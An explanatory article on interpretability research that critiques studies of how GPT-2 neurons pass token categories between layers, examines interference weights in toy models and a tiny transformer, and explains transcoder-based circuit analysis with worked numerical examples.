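One of the strongest connections into neuron 121 comes from neuron 3721 in layer 0. Pichat and colleagues label neuron 3721 "legal concepts", and they had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort its 100 core-tokens into five clusters:

| Cluster | Examples |
|---|---|
| Legal terms | patent, liability, arbitration |
| Accusations | allegation, accusation, disputed |
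| Claims and charges | billing, claim, charge |
| Legal actions | lawsuit, sue, litigation |
| Legal roles | defendant, lawyers, plaintiff |

Some of these 100 tokens are also core-tokens of neuron 121, including "charges", "claims", "accusations", "allegations" and "alleging". The papers call such tokens "taken" and the others "left". "Patent", "arbitration" and "plaintiff" are not among the examples of taken tokens.

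Neuron 121 also has strong connections from neurons 6356 ("document elements") and 5207 ("linguistic elements"), which contribute words such as "rumor" and "notorious". "Claim" and "allegedly" carry over from all three upstream neurons, while "purported", "reportedly", "alleges" and "alleged" carry over from two. These words fit neuron 121's label, "unverified assertions", well.

### Clipping as arithmetic

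Pichat and colleagues call this selection "categorical clipping", by analogy with cutting an object out of its background in a photograph. The downstream neuron responds to only a coherent part of the upstream neuron's category, here "legal allegations". They call the overall result "categorical restructuring", in which parts of several upstream categories combine into a new one.

The weighted sum can produce this without any extra machinery. Suppose "allegation" and "plaintiff" both have an activation of 2 in upstream neuron A, but only "allegation" also has an activation of 2 in upstream neuron B. If both weights are 0.5, the downstream sums are

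allegation: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2

plaintiff: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

If a token needs a sum of 1.5 to be among the downstream neuron's top 100, only "allegation" carries over.

Neuron A contributes the same amount for both tokens, so the difference between them must come from the rest of the sum. In this example that is neuron B, but in GPT-2 XL it could also be any other layer 0 neuron, an attention head or the token's embedding. If the embedding of "plaintiff" added 0.6, the token's sum would be 1.6 and it would carry over without any contribution from B. So we can tell from a list of carried-over tokens that other inputs matter, but not which ones.

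### What counts as dropping out

In 86% of pairs of strongly connected neurons, the two neurons share fewer than six core-tokens. "Selectivity" is the papers' term for this low overlap. The significance test adds nothing to this count, because Pichat and colleagues compared the 86% with an expected 5%. That figure would be right only if every overlap from 1 to 100 tokens were equally likely, and there was no reason to expect that.

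Most of the other results cover only the remaining 9,007 pairs, because the statistical tests need at least six tokens in each group. These pairs are the 14% of connections along which the most tokens carry over, so the results may not hold for a typical connection.

The cut-off at 100 tokens also makes the difference between carrying over and dropping out look sharper than it is, because a token ranked 101st downstream counts as dropped, just like one with no activation. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, from the same team, reports that in a sample of 614 layer 1 neurons, the ten weakest core-tokens have a mean activation of 1.38, against 3.02 for the ten strongest. Tokens just outside the top 100 are probably almost as active as the weakest ones inside it. "Plaintiff" could have a fairly high activation in neuron 121 and still count as dropped. The team doesn't report whether its results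 hold with a cut-off of 50 or 200.

### Similarity among the carried-over tokens

If clipping selects a coherent part of a category, the carried-over tokens should be closer in meaning than the upstream neuron's core-tokens as a whole. Pichat and colleagues call this "reduction". They measured it by the average cosine between the tokens' embeddings, first in GPT-2 XL's own embeddings and then in those of two other models:

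| Embeddings | Carried-over tokens | All upstream core-tokens | Pairs in which the carried-over tokens are more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | .537 | .399 | 95% |
| Alibaba's gte-large | .681 | .585 | 93% |
| BERT | .907 | .892 | 68% |

This is the strongest result in the two papers. A random selection of an upstream neuron's core-tokens would have the same average similarity as the full list, so it would score higher than the full list in only about half the pairs. The result also holds up well in Alibaba's embeddings. It is weaker in BERT's, and reverses there for one of the upstream neurons in the paper's worked example (.855 for the carried-over tokens, .889 for all core-tokens). The team attributes this to other models' embeddings being less suited to the way GPT-2 divides up words. That may be true, but it also makes the comparison a weaker independent check.

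The cause of the similarity is less clear, because the token embedding may again be a common cause. Even if the virtual weight from neuron 3721 were zero, neuron 121 could pick out a group of similar tokens from neuron 3721's list, since tokens with similar embeddings make similar direct contributions to neuron 121's sum. Neither paper compares these pairs with pairs of neurons that share core-tokens but have almost no connection.

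Tokens with similar embeddings don't always have similar meanings. Neuron 28 in layer 1 takes "be", "beau", "bes" and "beaver" from one upstream neuron, and these tokens have little in common except their spelling.

Pichat and colleagues also compared groups of tokens that reach the same downstream neuron from different upstream neurons. They expected "partial confluence", meaning groups that are related but not identical, because a token with support from several upstream neurons belongs to several groups. The average cosine between groups was .453 over 9,463 comparisons, and 72% of the values were below .5. This average is higher than the .399 among one upstream neuron's core-tokens. The difference may reflect some convergence, but the tokens would be somewhat alike anyway because they are all core-tokens of the same downstream neuron. The prediction is also very hard to refute, since almost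 any intermediate average would count as "partial".

### Two weak results from maps of the embeddings

Pichat and colleagues then looked at where the carried-over tokens lie among the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL's embeddings. They first used principal component analysis, which condenses many variables into a few axes. They added two variables to the dimensions to record whether a token had carried over, and gave these extra weight so that one axis would separate carried-over tokens from dropped ones. On average over 950 pairs of neurons, 36% of the dimensions pointed towards the carried-over tokens and 64% towards the dropped ones. The researchers conclude that clipping draws on a minority of the dimensions.

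They advise caution because the data only partly met the method's requirements. They list a requirement of ten tokens per variable, which means at least 16,000 tokens here, but each analysis had 100. With so many more dimensions than tokens, some direction will separate almost any two groups, including random ones. The 36% is also hard to interpret, because a dimension with lower values on the carried-over tokens distinguishes them just as well as one with higher values, but it counts towards the dropped tokens.

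The second method, t-SNE, plots the embeddings in two dimensions and is designed to keep similar tokens close together. In 87% of 1,610 pairs, the centre of the carried-over tokens was in a different quadrant from the centre of the dropped ones. That is only 12 percentage points above the 75% expected if the two centres were placed at random. The true baseline is probably higher than 75%, because the two groups together make up the whole plot, so when one centre is left of the middle, the other tends to be right of it.

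The individual plots are more convincing than the statistic. The tokens "reimburse", "insured", "deductible" and "obamacare" carry over from neuron 3537 to neuron 10 in layer 1, and all four are plainly related to health insurance. But the cosine comparison had already shown this kind of coherence, and its cause is just as uncertain here.

### Upstream activation and the chance of carrying over

Pichat and colleagues conclude that carried-over tokens don't occupy one continuous range of activation, a result they call "dispersion". They use it to argue that upstream activation alone doesn't determine which tokens carry over, since the carried-over tokens would then be the ones with the highest upstream activations. For each group of carried-over tokens, they took the average gap between the tokens' activations in the upstream neuron and subtracted the first quartile of the gaps among all 100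 core-tokens, the value that a quarter of the gaps fall below. The difference was positive in 88% of 9,007 groups, and equally often when they used activations in the downstream neuron.

The first quartile is too easy a standard. If 100 activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap is about 0.33 and the first quartile is about 0.13, so most random groups would also give a positive difference. The result shows only that the carried-over tokens are rarely bunched tightly together.

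The spread also doesn't show whether upstream activation matters. If every carried-over token had an upstream activation between 3 and 6, and every dropped token had one below 3, upstream activation would perfectly predict which tokens carry over, yet the carried-over tokens would still count as dispersed. Comparing the two groups' average upstream activations would show whether it matters, but neither paper reports this comparison.

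A later study, *Intra-neuronal attention within language models* (Pichat, Pogrund et al., 2025), gives better evidence of how meaning relates to activation within a single neuron. It used GPT-4o to sort each neuron's core-tokens into five clusters by meaning, then counted how many of the neuron's core-tokens fell within each cluster's range of activation. On average, the range held 4.5 to 5.1 times as many tokens as the cluster itself. A random group of 20 tokens out of 100 would give about 4.6, so the clusters are about as mixed as random groups. Only 18% to 31% of the neurons, depending on the layer and clustering method, had significantly different average activations between clusters.

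This result matters for clipping because it suggests that words for legal roles and words for accusations have similar activations in neuron 3721. If they do, neuron 121's activation can differ between them only because of inputs from other neurons, as in the example with neurons A and B.

By contrast, *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, by a different group, finds that different concepts have distinct ranges of activation in the same neuron, with minimal overlap, across several models and datasets. The two findings may be compatible, because Pichat's team looked only at the 100 tokens with the highest average activation, and a concept with a lower range wouldn't be on that list. Where the ranges are distinct, a positive weight would favour the concept with the highest range, so upstream activation alone could partly determine which tokens carry over.

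There is also some evidence that tokens activate a downstream neuron more strongly when several upstream neurons support them. If so, the most active tokens downstream should resemble several of the carried-over groups at once. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* finds this pattern in 78% of 614 neurons. But the average cosine is only slightly higher for the ten most active core-tokens (.427) than for the ten least active (.399), and the difference was significant in only 23% of the neurons. The paper also reports rank correlations of .78 to .85, but averaging over 612 neurons inflates them, as it does the priming result. A token can also resemble a group without activating the upstream neuron the group came from, so even a large difference would be only indirect evidence.

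### New categories or new labels

The last claim about restructuring is "distancing", the idea that downstream categories differ in meaning from the upstream categories they draw on. Pichat and colleagues compared GPT-4o's clusters for each downstream neuron with those for its strongly connected upstream neurons. For each pair, they subtracted the average similarity within the upstream cluster from the average similarity between the two clusters. The result was negative in 99.8% of 138,367 comparisons, with a mean of −.142.

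Almost any two clusters would give a negative value, because GPT-4o groups similar tokens into each cluster. Even "legal roles" and "legal actions", which both come from neuron 3721, would probably give one.

A count of shared tokens is more informative. On average, an upstream and a downstream cluster had 0.35 tokens in common. If two neurons had identical core-tokens in five identical clusters of 20, each cluster would share 20 tokens with its match and none with the other four, for an average of 4. The observed average is far lower, so the categories do differ. The paper's own test on these counts is much less demanding. By that test, 98% of comparisons have few shared tokens, but 80% would even for the two identical neurons.

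How new a category seems also depends on the clusters and their labels. Pichat and colleagues infer that neuron 121 constructs a new grouping because "legal allegations" was not one of the five clusters in neuron 3721. But GPT-4o created those clusters and had to produce exactly five. The carried-over examples mostly resemble the tokens in "accusations" and "claims and charges". If GPT-4o had merged those two, neuron 121 would have seemed to copy an existing cluster. The team acknowledges that the clusters result from GPT-4o's sorting and are not an intrinsic property of the neurons.

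Labels work especially poorly for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. "Document elements" is a poor description of a neuron that contributes words for speculative claims. Neuron 1 in layer 1 is labeled "cultural & social contexts", and takes "Argentine" and "Juan" from one upstream neuron, "transfer" and "stint" from another, and "goalkeeper" and "relegation" from a third. All six words would fit in a report on football transfers, but a reader wouldn't guess that from the label.

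Superposition could also explain the shared tokens. Many neurons may jointly represent a feature for allegations, with neurons 3721 and 121 each contributing a small part. The two would then share core-tokens even if the connection between them mattered little.

### An experiment on neuron 121

Neither paper changes an activation to measure the effect downstream, but such an experiment could test the clipping account. "Allegedly" carries over from neurons 3721, 6356 and 5207. If it is a core-token of neuron 121 because of their combined support, setting 6356 and 5207 to their average activations should lower "allegedly" considerably in the ranking, and perhaps remove it from the top 100. Raising those two neurons' activations on "plaintiff" should move "plaintiff" up. If the embedding mostly determines which tokens are selected, neither change should affect the ranking much.

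## Large weights with little effect in a one-layer transformer

Pichat and colleagues selected the ten upstream neurons with the largest virtual weights into each downstream neuron. This assumes that a large weight usually means a large influence. Superposition is a reason to doubt this, because it also connects unrelated features. Researchers at Anthropic call such connections interference weights if they are useless or harmful to the model's predictions. In a transformer small enough to examine weight by weight, they found a token whose largest virtual weight raises the score of a continuation that never follows it.

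### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest useful case has three features and a layer with two dimensions. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is to space them evenly, 120 degrees apart. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks of this kind, which compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then try to reconstruct the list:

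output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x holds the feature values, each column of W is one feature's direction, and the entries of WᵀW are the virtual weights from each feature to each output. If the directions have length 1, each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to its own output and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, to the other two. With a bias of zero, and features that are either 0 or 1:

| Active features | Sums for A, B, C | Outputs after ReLU | Correct outputs |
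|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

When only A is active, the negative weights cause no error because ReLU replaces the negative sums with zero. When A and B are both active, each reduces the other's output by 0.5, so both outputs are half what they should be.

This trade-off is still worthwhile if the features are rare. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.7% of inputs, and the average squared error over the three outputs is about 0.004. A network that stored two features perfectly and always output the average for the third would have an error of 0.0475, twelve times as much. The advantage depends on the nonlinearity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes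 the simpler case of two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear method leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Removing the −0.5 weight from A to B's output would never make the output worse, and would improve it whenever A and B are both active. But superposition prevents training from removing that weight alone. The network has no separate parameter for it, and turning A's direction away from B's also changes its angle to C's.

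Overlap can also be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and their directions overlapped so that "December" raised the output for "Christmas", which was likely to be high anyway. This kind of overlap was more common in networks with few dimensions or with a training penalty on large weights. Whether a weight helps or hurts therefore depends on which features occur together, which can't be determined from the weight alone.

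### The 2025 toy model

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, used the same kind of network to study connections. They treated it as a circuit that copies each feature to its own output through a bottleneck. The weights from features to their own outputs do the copying, and most of the others are interference. Their first version had 100 features, each active 2% of the time, and a bottleneck of 20 dimensions.

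The toy network reproduced some odd patterns that Anthropic had seen in 2023 in the weights between features and output tokens of a one-layer language model. The most informative pattern appeared when the researchers trained the toy network twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. This would be expected if interference weights are a by-product of how the features happened to fit together, since only connections that the task requires should reappear in every training run.

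In this version, size alone was a good guide to which weights were useful, so the test was too easy. In the language model, a feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) had useful and interference weights of similar sizes. The researchers therefore built a second version that must compute ReLU(Ax + v) using only 16 dimensions, where A is a fixed matrix of connections between 128 features and v is a constant of −0.1. A contains about 200 connections out of a possible 16,384. In the trained network, the weights for these connections overlap in size with the interference weights, so no size cut-off separates the two groups.

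Olah and colleagues propose two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weights and the ones the network would learn if it could set each virtual weight freely. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it does not increase the network's error. Both require computation for every pair of features, and a model with ten million features has 100 trillion pairs.

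The researchers want to separate the groups because they have different uses. Interference weights affect the network, and one hypothesis is that they contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. But they are mostly noise to anyone who wants to know which computations training selected. The researchers suggest that alignment research can probably ignore them, but warn that this needs serious scrutiny. Their note is informal, and they ask for low confidence in all of its claims.

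### A transformer as 331 million virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, also looked for large weights with little effect, in a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons, a residual stream of 256 numbers, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out LayerNorm, so each virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices, without the divisor σ that complicates the calculation in GPT-2.

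Because single neurons often respond to unrelated things, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder. This is a wider substitute, here with 4,096 units called features, that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input while keeping few features active at once. They add the transcoder's remaining error back as a correction, so the rewritten model makes exactly the same predictions as the original. Its virtual weights connect tokens, positions, features and logits, which are the scores the model gives to each candidate for the next token:

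| From | To | Route | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Logits | Direct | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions | Logits | Attention heads | 84 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Direct | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Attention heads | 84 million |
| Features | Logits | Direct | 17 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions | Attention scores | Attention heads | 105 million |

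The total is 331 million weights, about a hundred times the original's 2.9 million parameters. All of these weights are products of those parameters, so training could not set each weight independently.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". None of the three routes to the output ranks "E" first. The direct route adds most to "Mrs", attention adds most to "ely", and the MLP adds most to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because all three routes give it a fairly high score. The largest direct weight from "IN" itself goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text.

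### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. For a weight w that leads straight to the logit of some token, it is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [s² × p × (1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source (1 if the source is a token that is present, 0 if it is absent), p is the probability the model gives to the token the weight leads to, and the average runs over the whole text. The result approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight into a feature, they calculate how much the feature's activation would change, including whether it would switch on or off, and then how much that would change the logits.

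A large weight can have almost no effect because of the factor p × (1 − p). Suppose "IN" has a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 and a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3. When "IN" is present, the effects are about 0.00045 and 0.105, so the smaller weight has more than 200 times the effect of the larger one. Other routes have already pushed the first token's score so low that even a large boost leaves it very unlikely.

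Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, in units called nats. For a weight into a logit, an exact formula gives the rise:

rise in loss = ln(1 − p × (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the token comes next

If the token doesn't come next, the final sw term drops out. For the earlier weight of 1, with p at 0.3, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 when the token comes next and lowers it by 0.21 when it doesn't, so the weight helps on average if the token comes next more than 21% of the time. "utions" never comes next after "IN", so removing its weight can only lower the loss.

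A single pass over 537 million tokens was enough to measure the effectiveness of all 331 million weights. Helpfulness takes little compute to measure for weights into logits but much more for the rest. Most weights also help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to establish even whether a weight helps or hurts on average. The team therefore estimated average helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens.

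### Where weight size misleads

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and both are plausible after "IN" in capitals. The largest weight from "IN" is about three times the median size, but the most effective is 10,000 times as effective as the median.

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to its effect. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights help prediction by raising the scores of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for the endings of French and other European words has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking weights by effectiveness instead of size moves these down the list, though some harmful weights stay near the top.

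Some of these strange weights may be left over from short training rather than forced by superposition. Training used only about 98 million tokens, once each, and the loss was still falling when it stopped. Longer training would probably not remove all of these weights, since interference weights persisted in Olah and colleagues' toy network after further training. The scores also depend on the text, so a weight to Arabic script that is harmful in English and code could be useful elsewhere.

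One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, mainly in blocks of declarations in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but positions also reach the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Even at its largest, their sum was only about 30% of what the feature needs to become active, so judging by the direct weights alone would overstate the role of position.

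The input that activates the feature comes through attention from surrounding code, such as the token "public". Line breaks and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but the other whitespace tokens have strong negative direct weights to the feature, which keep it off or only weakly active there. The direct weight from the line break is positive but small. A list of only the largest positive weights would leave out the negative weights that make the feature respond mainly to line breaks.

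### Removing the least effective weights

If ineffective weights really are dispensable, removing them should barely change the predictions. The model's loss on new text was 3.38 nats, and it rose as follows when Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective:

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

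A rise of 0.07 means the model gives the correct token about 7% less probability on average. Removing the smallest weights instead hurt the model much more at every level of removal. The model performed badly when the least effective 99% of weights were removed, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters.

Most of the removed weights do very little. In the random sample, 48% of weights were helpful on average, about 13% had no effect, and the rest were harmful, though many of these averages were too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm was about a thirteenth of the total benefit. In every family of weights, the most helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

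So interference is common, but removing it doesn't make the model simple. The team estimates that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that other units, perhaps groups of tokens such as parts of speech, would need fewer connections.

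The estimate of total benefit also assumes that the effects of single weights are additive, which they aren't. In the three-feature example with all features active, B's output is 0 instead of 1, a squared error of 1. Removing either of the two negative weights into B cuts the error to 0.25, a gain of 0.75. These two gains sum to 1.5, but removing both weights can't reduce the error by more than 1.

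Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the 2025 toy model in *Matryoshka attribution*. They rebuilt the model's second version but froze the weights that compress the features, because this reproduced the original behaviour most reliably. They then trained a mask to decide which virtual weights to keep, judging the weights together instead of one at a time. The mask was far better than weight size at finding the connections in A. Keeping only the weights it ranked highest gave a lower error than keeping every weight, so removing interfering weights as a group can improve a network's output. That result comes from a toy model with known features and a known correct answer, neither of which exists for a language model.

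The same cuts are impossible in the original transformer because each virtual weight is a product of numbers that it shares with many others. No edit to the transformer's 2.9 million parameters removes just one virtual weight.

### Larger models

The method of the one-layer study can't be applied directly to a deep model. In one layer, a feature affects the logits only through its own fixed weights, so the team could calculate the effect of any change in its activation. In a deep model, the change also passes through all the later layers and, in most deep models, through LayerNorm. Turner and colleagues say their measures do not scale well to frontier models for most kinds of weight.

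Cheaper scores multiply the virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together. Anthropic's version for larger models is called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA = virtual weight × average of (upstream activation × downstream activation) / average downstream activation

A weight between two features scores zero if they are never active on the same token, even if the weight is large. Many virtual weights in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that are never active on the same token, even across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues found that scores of this type agree fairly well with effectiveness in the one-layer model.

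The formula can miss inhibition. If a negative weight keeps the downstream feature off whenever the upstream one is active, the product of the two activations is always zero, so TWERA gives the connection the same score as one with no effect. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that TWERA can differ widely from the underlying weights and also depends on the text used to compute the averages.

A small test suggests that the adjusted weights are still somewhat useful in deep models. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), collected ten groups of three to five features that activate on similar text. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. When the model was asked what colour grass is, for example, suppressing one "green" feature changed the answer to "red". Suppressing another had no effect, and that feature's strongest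 downstream connections were to features for numerical colour codes.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which feature mattered, and scored its guesses on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.457 when given only examples of the text that activates each feature, and 0.381 when also given the downstream features with the highest TWERA. The gain is modest, and the test covered ten groups. The researchers didn't try a list ranked by the plain virtual weights, so the gain may not come from TWERA's adjustment to those weights.

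### Choosing upstream neurons by weight

For neurons in GPT-2, weights may be a better guide than these examples suggest, since ranking by weight alone worked well for Knittel and Pfister in three of the four models. But they kept hundreds or thousands of inputs for most neurons, so a few connections with large weights but little effect would have made little difference, though they would matter much more in a list of ten.

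Interference could also explain the low overlap in core-tokens that Pichat and colleagues interpret as selectivity. If some of the large weights were a side effect of superposition, the neurons they connect would also share few core-tokens, even though the downstream neuron wasn't selecting anything, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from overlap counts.

A better list would account for activations. Suppose upstream neuron A has a virtual weight of 0.9 but an average activation of only 0.02 on the tokens of interest, while neuron B has a weight of 0.3 and an average activation of 2. Before LayerNorm, A adds 0.018 to the downstream sum on average and B adds 0.6, yet a ranking by weight puts A first. Successful inhibition shows up mainly on tokens where the downstream neuron is inactive, so the averages should include those tokens too.

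## Separating fixed connections from changing activations in GPT-2 small

A neuron's contribution to a later neuron is the product of a fixed virtual weight and the first neuron's activation, which changes with the input. Neither is easy to interpret in GPT-2, because thousands of neurons are active to some degree on every token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) therefore applies the same split to the features of transcoders, few of which are active at once. In GPT-2 small, a handful of these features accounted for most of a late layer's contribution to comparing two years. But later studies have found that a transcoder can match a layer's output without computing it in the same way.

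The method is now widely used. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies it to Qwen-3 language models, *DifFRACT* (2026) to an image generator, and *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) to models of biological cells.

### Training a transcoder

A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and has two vectors for each feature. The encoder vector sets how much each number in the input counts towards the feature's activation. The decoder vector is what the feature adds to the output, scaled by that activation:

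activation = ReLU(encoder vector · input + bias)

output = sum over all features of (activation × decoder vector) + output bias

The dot means multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding up the products. Training adjusts the vectors and biases to minimise

loss = squared error between the MLP's output and the transcoder's + λ × sum of the feature activations

The second term is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. Suppose one solution has a squared error of 0.50 and activations that add up to 20, while another has an error of 0.60 and activations that add up to 5. If λ is 0.001, the losses are 0.520 and 0.605, so the more accurate solution has the lower loss. Raising λ to 0.01 changes the losses to 0.70 and 0.65, so the sparser solution now has the lower loss.

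Dunefsky and colleagues gave each transcoder 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. For GPT-2 Small, that is 24,576 features, or eight for every neuron in the layer. They trained the transcoders on 60 million tokens of web text.

### Why a sparse autoencoder isn't enough

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same two sets of vectors and the same penalty, but it learns to reproduce its own input. Researchers can train one on an MLP layer's output and find, for example, a feature for surnames. These features describe what the output contains, but not how the MLP computed it. A typical SAE feature combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

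Researchers can still take a derivative through the MLP to estimate how a feature before it affects one after it. But the derivative depends on the slope of every neuron's activation function at its current input, so it changes from token to token. A derivative taken in one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activated the later feature there, but not whether English surnames do the same or whether Polish surnames have this effect in other sentences.

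A transcoder replaces the MLP's computation as well as its output. After finding a transcoder feature that matters downstream, a researcher can use its encoder vector to see which directions in the residual stream activate it, then look for earlier features that write in those directions.

### The two factors

The split follows from three steps. If the downstream feature is active, ReLU leaves its sum unchanged, so its activation is the encoder vector times the stream, plus a bias. Because the stream is a sum, each earlier MLP layer's contribution is the encoder vector times that layer's output. Replacing this output with the transcoder's version turns it into a sum over features, and each feature's share is

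contribution = upstream activation on this token × (upstream decoder vector · downstream encoder vector)

Dunefsky and colleagues call the first factor input-dependent and the second input-invariant. The second is again the virtual weight, but between features instead of neurons. The formula ignores the transcoder's error and treats LayerNorm as multiplication by a constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this LayerNorm approximation on attention heads and found it quite inaccurate.

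Suppose an upstream surname feature has the decoder vector (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a downstream feature has the encoder vector (1, 0.5, 2). The fixed connection is 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6. The surname feature has an activation of 5.0 on "Hawkins" and 0.5 on "Baker", and everything else in the downstream sum adds up to −1.0 on both tokens:

| Token | Upstream activation | Fixed connection | Contribution | Downstream sum | Downstream activation |
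|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Baker | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |

The connection is equally strong for both tokens, but on "Baker" the contribution is too small to activate the downstream feature.

### Back through an attention head

An attention head multiplies each token's residual stream by a fixed matrix before copying it. To trace an influence from an earlier token, the method multiplies the downstream encoder vector by the transpose of that matrix, which gives a new vector that applies at the earlier token.

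If a downstream feature has the encoder vector (1, 2), and a head halves the first number in the stream and quarters the second, applying the head's scaling to the encoder vector gives (0.5, 0.5). If an upstream feature at the earlier token has the decoder vector (0.8, 0.4), the fixed connection through this head is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. With an upstream activation of 5.0 and an attention weight of 0.4 between the two tokens, the contribution is 5.0 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.2. Of these three factors, only the activation and the attention weight change.

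To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature on one token, calculate how much each earlier feature and head contributes to it, keep the largest contributors, and repeat the process for each of those. They then merge the strongest paths into a graph. Because they hold attention weights at their observed values, the graph can show what a head copied from a token but not why the head attended to that token.

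### Reading connections with and without data

Calculating the fixed factor doesn't require running the model. For example, multiplying a first-layer feature's encoder vector by every token embedding ranks the vocabulary by how much each token directly activates the feature. For one feature, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish and other Eastern European surnames.

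Two features with a large fixed connection may never be active on the same token, as with many interference weights. *Circuit Insights* addresses this with WeightLens, a method that describes features from their weights. It considers only connections that are far stronger than the rest, collects the tokens they point to, runs each token through the model, and keeps only those that activate the feature. This check is needed because some strong connections don't hold in every context. Features that depend on context may get no description.

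In nine case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues used both fixed connections and activations to try to work out what a feature in layer 8 responds to. They could see the activations on a prompt, but not its words. For feature 355, the largest contributions came from earlier features whose fixed connections pointed to semicolons, years, opening brackets and surnames. The researchers guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in academic citations, then confirmed this by reading the text.

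In another case, the trace of feature 235 missed that it responds to "caught" as a participle. The feature seemed to depend almost entirely on the current token, and the researchers guessed that it responds to "caught" and its synonyms. In the original model, its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders had lost most of the distinction, so no circuit built from them could fully explain it.

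### Tests on three models

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs in GPT-2 Small, which they put at 120 million parameters, and in two Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion. In each model, they replaced one MLP layer's output with the transcoder's or SAE's output and measured the loss on 3.2 million tokens. For a given number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. This is impressive because a transcoder has to compute the layer's output from its input, while an SAE is given the output it has to reproduce. But the comparison may favour transcoders somewhat, because the researchers chose the learning rate for transcoders and used it for SAEs too.

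They also examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and no pattern in 1. For the SAE features, the counts were 38 and 4. These differences are too small to show that either kind is easier to interpret.

### Comparing two years

The prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) scored GPT-2 small on such prompts by taking the total probability of all later years minus that of the start year and earlier years. The average score was 81.7%, where 100% is perfect.

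The experiment used path patching to find the mechanism. This method changes what one component passes along a chosen route and leaves the other routes alone. The experiment replaced the start year with 01 on one route at a time and measured how much the score fell. A few attention heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, where MLP layers 8 to 11 use it. When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was still 72.7%. Layer 10 matters most for its direct effect on the output, and patching that route cut performance by 56%.

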